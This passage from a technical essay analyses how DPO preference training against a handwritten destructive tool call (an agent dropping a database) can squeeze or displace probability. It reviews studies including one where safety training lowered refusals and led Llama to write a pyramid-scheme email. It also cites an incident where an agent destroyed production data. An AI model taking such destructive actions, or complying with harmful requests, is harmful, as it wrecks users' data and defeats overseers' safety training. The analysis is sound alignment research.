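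In the database pair, most of the 40 rejected tokens may come after the agent has committed to dropping the database. If the token that commits it has a log-probability of −27, the agent reaches the later tokens only about once in 500 billion runs. Users won't see any squeezing that stays in those later contexts. Pushing down the later tokens can affect the agent's ordinary behavior only because the same parameters also produce the probabilities in other contexts.

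The amount of squeezing in those contexts should also depend on why the command is improbable. If the decision is rare but the wording is the agent's own, each later token might have a probability of 93%. A step of size 1 against such a token lowers its logit by only 0.07. The token is also the likeliest in its context, so the step can't squeeze probability into it. If the wording is foreign to the agent, the rejected call contains unlikely tokens throughout, and each one receives nearly the full push. A destructive call that the model wrote itself under special instructions should therefore cause less squeezing than one that a developer typed by hand. Ren and Sutherland's experiments did not separate the two cases.

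The two responses can also diverge before the destructive word. Suppose the chosen response calls a backup tool, while the rejected one calls the database tool and then writes DROP. The responses diverge at the tool's name, so no push toward a chosen word offsets the push against DROP. The agent enters this context, an open call to the database tool, all the time. The table of four words describes this situation. The pair also pushes down the name of the database tool, which the agent needs for harmless work.

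### Legitimate uses of the same tool

A user may have good reason to ask an agent to drop something, such as an old test table. Training against a reckless DROP can make this harder too. In Ren and Sutherland's simple classifier, a step in one context $u$ changes the logits in another context $o$ by a fixed fraction:

$$\Delta z(o) = k\,\Delta z(u), \qquad k = \frac{h_o \cdot h_u}{\|h_u\|^2}$$

Here $h_u$ and $h_o$ are the feature vectors of the two contexts. The fraction $k$ is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

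Suppose $k$ is 0.5, and that when the user asks the agent to delete the test table, the agent's next word is DROP with a probability of 90%, SELECT with 6%, SHOW with 3% and VACUUM with 1%. The step against the reckless DROP also lowers this legitimate DROP from 90% to 81% and doubles SELECT to 12%, so the agent becomes more likely to read the table instead of deleting it.

In the dangerous context, which the developer wanted to make safer, the same step lowered DROP's probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the legitimate use, the probability fell by more than a thousand times as much. DROP's log-probability fell further in the dangerous context, but its probability there was already close to zero.

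A chosen response at the same position would not prevent this. If SHOW were the chosen word in the dangerous context, the squeezing terms would cancel, but the logit of DROP would still fall by 0.5 in the legitimate context, leaving its probability there at 82%.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. In a real network, the similarity between two contexts depends on how every weight affects their logits, and it can change during training. Ren lists three factors that govern how far squeezing spreads to another response: how severe it is in the training context, how similar the two contexts are to the model, and how confident the model currently is in the other response. A capable agent may represent a request to free disk space and a request to drop a test table quite differently, in which case $k$ would be small and so would the damage. But both contexts involve the same tool and nearly the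 same command, so a developer has reason to check, for example by collecting requests for which deletion is correct and tracking the log-probability of the correct call during training.

### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on six small language models: four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, or UltraFeedback.

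To see what happened to other responses, the researchers prepared several types of probe response for each of 500 training prompts. These included the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions, a random English sentence, and the chosen response with its words shuffled. They then tracked the average log-probability of each type during training.

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses kept growing, as intended. But after a brief rise in some runs, the chosen response's log-probability fell too, though more slowly than the rejected one's. Paraphrases of the chosen response also lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so training did distinguish between the two sides. Even so, nearly all the tracked text became less probable, including text that resembled neither response.

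They found the missing probability in what they call the greedy response. At each position in the chosen response, they gave the model the preceding tokens and recorded the log-probability of its most likely next token. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight DPO epochs (passes through the training data). In a 100-token response, that rise would take the typical probability of the most likely token from 32% to 53%. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the chosen response's log-probability from −130 to −90.

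Each token in the greedy response is the most likely one given the chosen response's earlier tokens, not the greedy response's own, so the model wouldn't necessarily write that response. The most likely token at a position can also change during training. The measurement therefore shows that the policy became more confident in its top choices, but not that it came to favor one particular answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

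Once the two responses diverge, DPO pushes tokens down only in the rejected response's contexts, but Ren and Sutherland saw the greedy response gain probability in the chosen response's contexts. The pull towards the chosen tokens is unlikely to explain this rise, since those tokens lost probability overall. More plausibly, squeezing spread from the rejected response's contexts to the chosen response's through shared parameters. In his thesis, Ren repeated the measurement on randomly shuffled text, which no training pair contained, and the most likely tokens gained probability there too.

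Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO, at the same learning rate, on models that had first had zero, one or ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. After more fine-tuning, the probe responses lost probability faster during DPO. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked. But it also makes the rejected responses less probable, so it's unclear from this experiment which change mattered more. When Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned on both responses in each pair, which made the rejected ones more likely before DPO, the greedy response gained less probability.

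Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report a similar pattern for the smallest Pythia model on Anthropic-HH. They propose weakening the push on rejected responses that are already improbable, and measured ordinary DPO for comparison. It changed the average log-probabilities as follows:

| Type of response | Change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Likeliest tokens | +5.85 |
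| Rest of the distribution | −24.76 |

The most likely tokens gained much less than in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, but the rest of the distribution lost almost as much as the rejected responses did. The margin of 14.45 nats looks like a clear success but doesn't show this loss.

The rejected responses in these experiments were ordinary chat answers, and some were quite reasonable. A response that drops a database is a more extreme case, and the formulas suggest that because it is so rare, more of the top response's gain in probability would come from other responses. These measurements don't show how large the effect would be in a much bigger model that calls tools, or after training on a dataset in which only a few pairs are catastrophic.

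### From single tokens to whole responses

The proofs concern one token in one context, so they don't directly cover a 40-token command. Ren tried to narrow this gap with a toy model that had a 16-token vocabulary, predicted each token from the one before, and learned from random sequences. When Ren trained it only to raise the probability of chosen sequences, its predictions became flatter. When Ren paired each chosen sequence with an equally weighted rejected one of the same length, the predictions became more peaked. The effects of the chosen and rejected sequences therefore did not cancel, even though they do for two single tokens in the same context.

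Ren's explanation is that "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". Pulling up the chosen sequences raises whatever tokens they contain, and these vary from one sequence to the next. Pushing down the rejected sequences keeps raising the most likely token, which is often the same one each time, so its small gains add up over many tokens. Random sequences are a crude substitute for language, but the experiment shows that pairing alone doesn't prevent squeezing.

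*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument directly to whole sequences and applies it to on-policy reinforcement learning, but its proof has an error. The proof lowers the log-probability of one sequence, leaves the others unchanged and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Under that update, the probability of every other sequence rises by the same factor, yet the paper concludes that almost all of them fall. Squeezing occurs only if the update also raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, a step the proof omits.

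Their measurements are also weak evidence. They compared the average log-probability of greedy answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, before and after training. On the 2024 problems, it rose from −124.3 to −122.4 with GRPO and to −121.9 with GSPO, a related method. On the 2025 problems, three methods have the same value to seven decimal places, which suggests a mistake in the table. The small rises on the 2024 problems would fit the idea that on-policy training causes less squeezing because it seldom pushes down very rare responses. But the answers can change with training, and the rises could come from shorter answers, which usually have higher log-probabilities.

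Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply the theory to models that process both images and text. They focus on "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. DPO's gradient weight should eventually shrink the gradient from such pairs to almost nothing, but they argue that this happens too late. They point to the range where σ(βm) is between 0.8 and 0.99, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to margins m of about 14 to 46 nats.

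The database pair would still have 40% of its initial gradient weight when it enters this range, and the earlier pushes are even stronger. Any squeezing would therefore begin with the first updates, when the command's probability is already negligible.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor that approaches zero as the response becomes improbable. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary DPO left the score on MMBench, a test of visual understanding, at 84.9, the same as before training, while their method raised it to 89.6. Their method also changes the supervised stage and uses mostly on-policy rejected responses, but in their ablations most of the improvement came from the new factor. The scores are consistent with the idea that pushing down already improbable responses does harm, but a benchmark doesn't measure whether the probability went to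 the most likely output.

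## Why the chosen response can lose probability too

Squeezing takes probability from responses outside the pair, and in Ren and Sutherland's runs the chosen response lost some as well. Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the DPO loss but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends below its starting value. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 30 nats and the chosen one's by 10, the pair's loss still drops from 0.69 to 0.13 at β = 0.1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a more extreme case in which both probabilities go to zero.

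Whether this matters depends on which responses gain the probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. "Harmful" is a clearer term here because it avoids confusion with catastrophic tool calls. Suppose the database agent still lists the backups and asks first, but phrases its question differently. The log-probability of the chosen response could fall by 20 nats without any change that a user would notice. If the agent instead deletes the log folder more often, its behavior has become worse, even though the drop is the same 20 nats.

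DPO has improved many chat models, so displacement is probably benign much of the time, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The prompt contains a statement and asks the model whether it would say such a thing. The chosen and rejected responses were two different one-token words. They repeated this with up to ten prompts per word pair and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

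| Model | Chosen / rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Change from the start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 96% to 27% | +18 points |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% to 1% | no clear gain |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 99% to 77% | +71 points |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% to 44% | +84 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% to 3% | no clear gain |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% to 39% | +86 points |

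Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two steps of training, and it often followed a steep rise. In four of the six rows, the chosen word was more probable at step 100 than at the start, so under the definition above no displacement had occurred by then. In the other two rows, most of the probability had gone to variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front.

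When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 40 percentage points by step 5 in all eight stable runs. By step 25, " no" with a leading space had gained 90 points and "Yes" was no longer among the biggest gainers. So the model went through a stage of giving the opposite answer. A developer who trains on one prompt for 100 steps might never notice this, but an ordinary DPO run uses each pair only a few times, so training could end during such a stage.

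Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the supervised fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

### Why moving away from "Never" can favor "Yes"

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$, which corresponds to the feature vector in Ren and Sutherland's classifier. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, called its unembedding, $W_i$. The token's logit is the inner product $W_i \cdot h$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

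The chosen token always gained probability in Ren and Sutherland's classifier because $h$ stays fixed there. In a real network, training also moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, from the rejected token's unembedding toward the chosen token's, which changes the logit of every other token.

In a one-dimensional example, the unembeddings of "Never", "No" and "Yes" are −2, −1 and +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the update moves $h$ in the positive direction. Moving $h$ by one unit changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. The pair was meant to favor "No", but the update favors "Yes" more because "Yes" lies further in the positive direction.

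Razin and colleagues derive the exact rate at which the chosen token's log-probability changes. With $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $w$ for the pair's gradient weight,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_c = w\Big[A - (1-p_c+p_r)\,W_c\cdot W_r - \sum_{z\neq c,r} p_z\, W_z\cdot(W_c-W_r)\Big]$$

The first term, $A$, is never negative and includes the direct upward effect on the chosen token's probability. The second term lowers that probability when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The third lowers it when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction $W_c - W_r$, as the unembedding of "Yes" does in the example.

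If the rejected token has negligible probability, the bracket simplifies to

$$(1-p_c)\Big[\|h\|^2 + (W_c-\bar W)\cdot(W_c-W_r)\Big]$$

where $\bar W$ is the average unembedding of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The rejected token's probability no longer appears. Making an already negligible token rarer changes nothing here, and whether the chosen token falls depends on the geometry. With the invented numbers above, and "Yes" as the only other likely token, the second term is −2, so "No" falls if $\|h\|^2$ is below 2.

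Measurements of real unembeddings fit this explanation. Razin and colleagues split $W_c - W_r$ into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations in the table. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the parallel part, so almost all of the movement in $h$ was perpendicular to the unembedding of "No".

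The analysis assumes training can adjust $h$ directly. In a real network, $h$ is the output of many layers with shared weights, so the actual balance between the direct pull and the movement of $h$ may differ from the formula's.

### The CHES score

Longer responses have one hidden embedding per token, and an update at any of these positions can affect all the others. Razin and colleagues show that displacement then also depends on the inner products between hidden embeddings. A coefficient between −2 and 2 multiplies each inner product. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive for the models and datasets they examined, so they set all of them to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

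$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c,y_r) = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2, \qquad H = \sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k$$

$H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings $h_k$ over the chosen and the rejected response, where each $h_k$ is computed from the prompt and the response's first $k-1$ tokens. The inner product $H_c \cdot H_r$ estimates how strongly lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. Subtracting $\|H_c\|^2$ accounts for how strongly training on the chosen response raises its own probability. When the score is higher, the chosen response is expected to lose more probability, or gain less. Computing the score takes a single pass of the model over the pair, with no training.

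Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score, took subsets of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points between, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced more displacement. Chosen responses gained some log-probability in the bottom subset and lost the most in the top one. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

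Part of this success may come from length. Almost all hidden embeddings point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of their inner products were positive. If all the embeddings were the same vector of length 1, the score would be $T_c(T_r - T_c)$, where $T_c$ and $T_r$ are the token counts of the chosen and rejected responses, and it would be positive whenever the rejected response was longer. The pairs with extreme scores fit this pattern. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected response is 16 tokens with no recipe. Longer rejected responses apply more pushes, so length could be a real cause of displacement, but the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of similarity.

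For selecting training data, Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalized score, which replaces the two sums with averages:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}(y_c,y_r) = \bar h_c\cdot\bar h_r - \|\bar h_c\|^2$$

In the extreme case above, this score is 0 for every pair, whatever the lengths.

### Safety training that removed refusals

In the most important experiment for safety, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself and chose a refusal over an answer that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, they used a reward model to pick the better one. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

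Training made both models less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out for testing. In one case, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme after DPO, though it had twice refused to do so before.

Some of the pairs contained two compliant answers, and training toward one of those would reduce refusals. But refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals. None of those pairs favored compliance, so displacement is the natural explanation.

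They then tried two other datasets. One kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, about 18 pairs by the sizes they give. The other consisted of "gold" pairs, each with one clear refusal and one clearly compliant answer, written by various models and labeled by people. The chosen responses changed by these average amounts:

| Training data | Gemma-2B-IT (nats) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (nats) |
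|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| Lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering the data by CHES raised the refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did, yet the log-probability of the chosen refusals still fell by 45.7 and 27.7 nats. This displacement was benign, presumably because other refusals gained the probability. A developer who watched only the chosen log-probability would have seen bad results on both the filtered and unfiltered data, although the filtered data made the models safer.

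Displacement disappeared with the gold pairs, which is encouraging for anyone training on a pair that contrasts as sharply as the database pair. But the gold runs used a learning rate of 1e-6, a fifth of the rate in the other runs. The gold refusals also came from other models, so they probably started with lower log-probabilities and had more room to rise. The database agent already writes its chosen response regularly, so that response is more like the refusals that lost probability.

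### Small edits, entangled gradients and an argument about averages

Other researchers had explained the chosen response's drop in probability differently. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO-Positive loss, observed the drop when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits.

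A pair that differs in one token shows how this can happen. The pull and the push cancel before that token. After it, both responses continue with the same tokens, so training pulls each of them up in the chosen context and pushes it down in the rejected one. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the logits of the next token change by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,(p'_i - p_i)$$

where $p$ is the distribution after the chosen token and $p'$ the one after the rejected token. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 60% after the chosen token and 40% after the rejected one, with a single alternative. A step of size 1 cuts the 60% to about 50%. The chosen response loses probability because the model was more confident in the right place.

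The Bitcoin price calls in *TOUMAII*, which differ only in whether they use "usd" or "USD", are pairs of this kind. So is a pair built from the PocketOS incident in which the chosen call deletes a staging volume and the rejected call sends the same request with the production volume's identifier. A pair becomes more prone to this effect as the developer isolates the harmful detail more precisely. However, in tests by Razin and colleagues on ordinary preference data, a small number of edits between the two responses did not predict displacement.

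Yuan and colleagues give a condition that covers every pair. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. For one small step, with $C$ as the learning rate times the pair's gradient weight,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) \approx C\left(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r) \approx C\left(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

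Yuan and colleagues use the term gradient entanglement for the way each response's change in log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. If $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the chosen log-probability falls when $g_c \cdot g_r$ is greater than $\|g_c\|^2$, and the rejected one rises when $g_c \cdot g_r$ is greater than $\|g_r\|^2$. The margin grows in either case. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, they found that both log-probabilities rose in some runs and fell in others.

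The CHES score has the same form as their condition, but uses sums of hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It approximates the condition with less compute than the exact test, which requires two gradients for every pair.

Whether the chosen response loses probability also depends on the relative size of the gradients. If the rejected gradient is three times as long as the chosen one, the chosen response falls whenever the angle between them is less than about 70 degrees. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often longer. A catastrophic rejected response should make the imbalance worse. In logit space, a token with a probability of 93% has a gradient of length at most 0.1, while a token of negligible probability has one longer than 1. If the agent nearly always writes the chosen response and almost never the rejected one, even a weak overlap between the gradients is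 enough to lower the chosen response. The fall per step is small, though, because it can't exceed $C$ times the product of the two lengths. The same imbalance makes the database command unlikely to rise.

Another argument concerns averages. If responses come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right) \le 0$$

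The KL divergence between two distributions is positive unless they are identical. So if supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference model to produce responses with the same distribution as the chosen ones, any change to the policy's distribution must lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses. This supports a suggestion by Rafailov and co-authors, discussed by Razin and colleagues, that this fine-tuning causes displacement. It can't be the whole cause, since displacement also occurred without any fine-tuning.

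The argument applies to a developer who samples the chosen responses from the agent and pairs each with a handwritten disastrous one. On average over such samples, the chosen log-ratio can't be meaningfully positive, but it doesn't have to fall far. If a policy lowered the log-probability of the database command by 46 nats and kept the relative probabilities of all other responses the same, the average log-ratio would be about −4 trillionths of a nat. If the sampled responses lose several nats of log-probability, training has changed the agent's ordinary behavior far more than removing the command required.

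The argument is weaker when a judge picks the chosen response from two samples. The average change in log probability over both samples still can't exceed zero, but the chosen responses can rise on average if the rejected ones fall by at least as much.

### Is a rare rejected response worse, or a similar one?

The squeezing and similarity accounts seem to lead to opposite predictions about the database pair. According to Ren and Sutherland, pushing down a less likely response does more damage to the rest of the distribution, while Razin and colleagues argue that pairs do more damage when the responses are more alike. A handwritten command to drop the database is very unlikely, which implies more damage on the first account, but it also looks very different from a question about backups, which implies less on the second.

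| Rejected response | Squeezing account | Similarity account |
|---|---|---|
| Another polite question, in the agent's own words | mild | severe |
| The same question in foreign wording | severe | severe |
| Deleting the log folder, in the agent's own words | mild | moderate |
| Dropping the database, typed by hand | severe | mild, unless the call is long |

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement, because the pull on the chosen token cancels it in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyzed. Ren and Sutherland consider the two sets of conclusions compatible. The mathematics mostly supports them, because squeezing is already part of the theorem behind CHES. Before Razin and colleagues set the coefficients to 1, the one that links a chosen token $c$ to a different rejected token $r$ was

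$$\alpha = \sum_j p_j\,p'_j - p'_c - p_r$$

where $p$ is the distribution in the chosen token's context and $p'$ the one in the rejected token's. If the contexts are the same, this becomes $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_c - p_r$. That is the formula for squeezing from the four-word example with its sign reversed. The coefficient is positive, and the chosen token suffers, when the chosen token is too improbable to benefit from the squeeze.

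The two accounts therefore describe two factors of one product. Probabilities determine the coefficient, and the similarity of the contexts determines the inner product it multiplies. Without some similarity, squeezing affects only contexts the agent never enters. Similarity has little effect if the rejected tokens were nearly certain, because the coefficients are then close to zero. For a rejected token with 93% probability, the coefficient can't exceed about 0.14.

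This also explains how a long rejected response can overcome the pull on the chosen one. If the chosen response is the single token VACUUM, with the probabilities from the four-word table, its pull on itself has a coefficient of 1.26. The push from one rejected token with negligible probability in the same context has a coefficient of only 0.36. But if the rejected response had four such tokens, all in contexts the model represented identically, their pushes would add up to 1.44, which is more than the pull. Real contexts differ more than that, and the example leaves out the movement of the hidden embeddings, but a 40-token call has many positions at which pushes can accumulate.

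*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly attributes the direction of the changes to the similarity of the two gradients, and their size to the initial probabilities. But it measures size as change in probability, not log-probability. By that measure, a response with probability $10^{-13}$ will always change little, even if training against it shifts the probabilities of many other responses. The paper also tracked Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct during DPO and found that the chosen log-probability rose slowly before it fell, much as it did in the one-word experiments.

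*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026), which presents a method for training tool-using agents, adds a reason to expect trouble from handwritten responses in particular. When the rejected actions are sampled from the reference model, the pushes against them cancel out on average at the start of training, because each action appears among them in proportion to its probability. This leaves a pull toward the chosen actions, in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning. A handwritten command appears in the data far more often than the model would produce it, so the push against it does not cancel.

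None of these studies varied probability and similarity separately, so the relative importance of the two is unknown. A developer could measure it by comparing the four kinds of rejected response in the table while keeping the chosen response and the learning rate the same. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) attributes displacement to pairs of responses that the model treats as similar, which suggests that similarity is still the more common explanation.

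### How similar are the two responses in the database pair?

A careful question and a disastrous response look very different to a person, but the model's hidden embeddings of them may differ much less. Both responses follow the same system prompt, tool descriptions and request, and both may contain a tool call in the same JSON format. These shared features are unrelated to danger, but they can make the hidden embeddings alike. Chen and Yuille similarly warn that a pair's margin mixes the agent's decision with the format of the call, so training may partly reward a format. They write both actions of each pair in the same format and vary that format during training.

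A shared opening does not remove the problem. Let $P$ be the summed hidden embeddings of the opening, and $A$ and $B$ those of the chosen and rejected continuations. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = (P+A)\cdot(B-A)$$

The opening's inner product with itself cancels, as do the pull and push on its tokens. But $P$ is still in the first bracket because the opening is part of the chosen response, so updates at later tokens can lower the opening's probability too.

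Length probably matters more. Suppose the chosen response has 60 tokens and, again as an extreme case, that all hidden embeddings are the same vector of length 1. With the 40-token command as the rejected response, the CHES score is −1,200, which suggests little displacement. If the developer instead rejects a whole 400-token trajectory, in which the agent reasons, makes several calls and finally drops the database, the score rises to 20,400. A single destructive call is therefore a safer rejected response than a long trajectory that ends in one. Most of the extra tokens would also belong to harmless steps that the agent needs for other tasks.

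Other pairs in the dataset can also lower the chosen response's probability, as Razin and colleagues prove for one-token responses. This can happen when two pairs contradict each other, for example when the first chooses DROP for deleting an old test table and the second rejects it. It can also happen without a contradiction, if the second pair's chosen token is more probable on the first prompt than the second pair's rejected token. A pair with a catastrophic rejected token almost always meets this condition because that token's probability is so low. A hundred pairs that all choose a question to the user could therefore lower the probability of correct answers that start with anything else, if the model represents the prompts similarly.

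### Could the log folder deletion gain?

The near miss gains probability if it lies in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, as "Yes" did. At first sight it doesn't, because deleting the log folder is less destructive than dropping the database but more destructive than asking a question. Moving away from the database command should therefore favor the question most of the three. Excessively cautious responses, such as refusing to free any disk space, lie even further in that direction.

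But the model's embeddings encode more than destructiveness. Suppose they also encode which tool the agent uses, on a second scale that runs from the command line through a plain question to the database tool. With destructiveness as the first coordinate and tool as the second, the question is at (0, 0), dropping the database at (3, 1) and deleting the log folder from the command line at (1, −1). The direction from rejected to chosen is (−3, −1). Its inner product with the log folder deletion is −2, against 0 for the question, so the deletion becomes less likely relative to the question. If the choice of tool counts twice as much, the coordinates become (3, 2) and (1, −2), and the inner product is +1. The deletion now gains more than the question does, because training has pushed the model away from the database tool rather than away from destruction. The direct pull on the chosen response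 could still outweigh this. The numbers are invented, but the PocketOS agent also destroyed its data without a database command.

Razin and colleagues say it is hard to predict which responses of several tokens will gain probability. A search found no DPO studies that track the chosen response's log-probability on tool calls. *FinTrace* (2026) trained models to call financial tools, but it measured task scores instead. DPO after supervised fine-tuning changed the tool-calling F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary calls, from 0.58 to 0.56 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.64 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter model's small loss could reflect displacement or many other things.

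The nearest direct measurement comes from reinforcement learning. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) trained search agents with GRPO and found that correct responses frequently lost likelihood, until training collapsed. It attributes this partly to openings that correct and incorrect trajectories share, and partly to tool results unlike anything the model would write. Displacement evidently also happens in agents that use tools. However, these agents learned from their own failed searches rather than from disasters that someone had written for them.

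A developer can check whether the near miss has become more common by counting how often the agent deletes the log folder before and after training. If it does so in 5% of runs before training, detecting a rise to 10% with reasonable confidence takes about 435 runs before training and another 435 after.

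## What a model can learn from a pair it already ranks correctly

A sceptic would argue that training on the database pair cannot improve the agent. The agent already assigns a much higher probability to its usual question about backups than to the command, so there is no wrong ranking to correct. DPO lowers the command's probability until the pair saturates, but users notice no change because the agent almost never issued the command anyway. Neither response mentions the log folder, which the agent deletes in 5% of runs. At best the agent behaves as it did before, and at worst squeezing or displacement makes it worse.

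The reply is that a language model has no separate setting for each response. The same weights produce the probabilities of every action, so an update against one destructive command may also weaken others that never appear in training. For a small step, the log-probability of any response $y$, whether or not the pair contains it, changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y) \approx C\; g_y\cdot(g_c - g_r)$$

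As before, each $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability, and $C$ sets the size of the step. The model becomes less likely to delete the log folder if the gradient for that response overlaps more with the gradient for the database command than with the gradient for the question. The dispute is about the sign and size of the inner product between the log-folder gradient and the difference of the other two.

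### A theorem about responses outside the data

Theorem 4.1 of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to settle the matter in the sceptic's favor. Let $\mathcal{D}_u$ be the distribution that supplies pairs of responses before anyone labels them, and let its support be the set of responses that have some chance of appearing. For a high-reward response $y_h$, the theorem states that one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes nothing outside the support:

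$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_t(y_h \mid x) \quad \text{if } y_h \notin \mathrm{supp}(\mathcal{D}_u)$$

The paper concludes that developers must put good responses into the data if they want the model to produce them. The proof doesn't depend on the reward, so it also applies to bad responses. If no pair contains the log folder deletion, its probability should stay at 5%.

The proof treats the log-ratio of each response, $f(x,y)$, as a quantity that training can adjust by itself. With $\alpha$ as the learning rate, and without terms of order $\alpha^2$, the update is

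$$f_{t+1}(x,y) = f_t(x,y) - \alpha\,\frac{\delta\mathcal{L}}{\delta f}(x,y)$$

The loss doesn't depend on the log-ratio of a response that appears in no pair, so the last term is zero and the log-ratio doesn't change. In terms of the earlier formula, the proof assumes that the gradients of different responses never overlap, as if the policy were a lookup table with one entry per response.

Even a lookup table would not satisfy the theorem exactly, because its probabilities must add up to one. If the chosen response gains probability, the probabilities of all other responses must shrink by a common factor. This hardly matters for two long strings with tiny probabilities. The assumption of no overlap matters much more. Under that assumption, Proposition 4.2 of the paper implies that a response preferred every time it appears always gains probability, but Razin and colleagues measured many chosen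 responses that lost probability.

The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback pairs raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with a baseline's, from 12.7% to as much as 36.5%. Answers to the test questions lie outside the support of the training data, so a lookup table trained on the same pairs could not have improved. The theorem shows that the DPO loss alone places no constraint on unseen responses, so how their probabilities change in practice depends on the network.

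### What a shared direction could do

The destructiveness scale from the earlier example puts the question at 0, the log folder deletion at 1 and the database command at 3. Suppose training moves the model only along this scale, multiplying the probability of an action at position $d$ by $e^{-ad}$ and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. The pair's margin is then $3a$.

When the margin reaches 10 nats, $a$ is 3.3. If the agent's only other common action is asking the question, it now deletes the log folder in 0.2% of runs, down from 5%. At β = 0.1, the pair still has more than half its initial gradient weight at this margin. The agent would therefore have unlearned its real mistake well before saturation, even though the pair does not include that mistake.

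The same movement would also make the model less likely to delete an old test table when the user asks it to. If that action is at position 1 on the scale, its probability falls from 90% to about 24%. The scale doesn't account for whether the user requested the action. Moving along a scale of "destroys things without checking" instead would not make the requested deletion less likely.

These numbers depend on an invented scale, and a real update mixes many directions. Experiments would have to show whether a pair the model already ranks correctly can improve anything.

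### Preferring its own answers to a weaker model's

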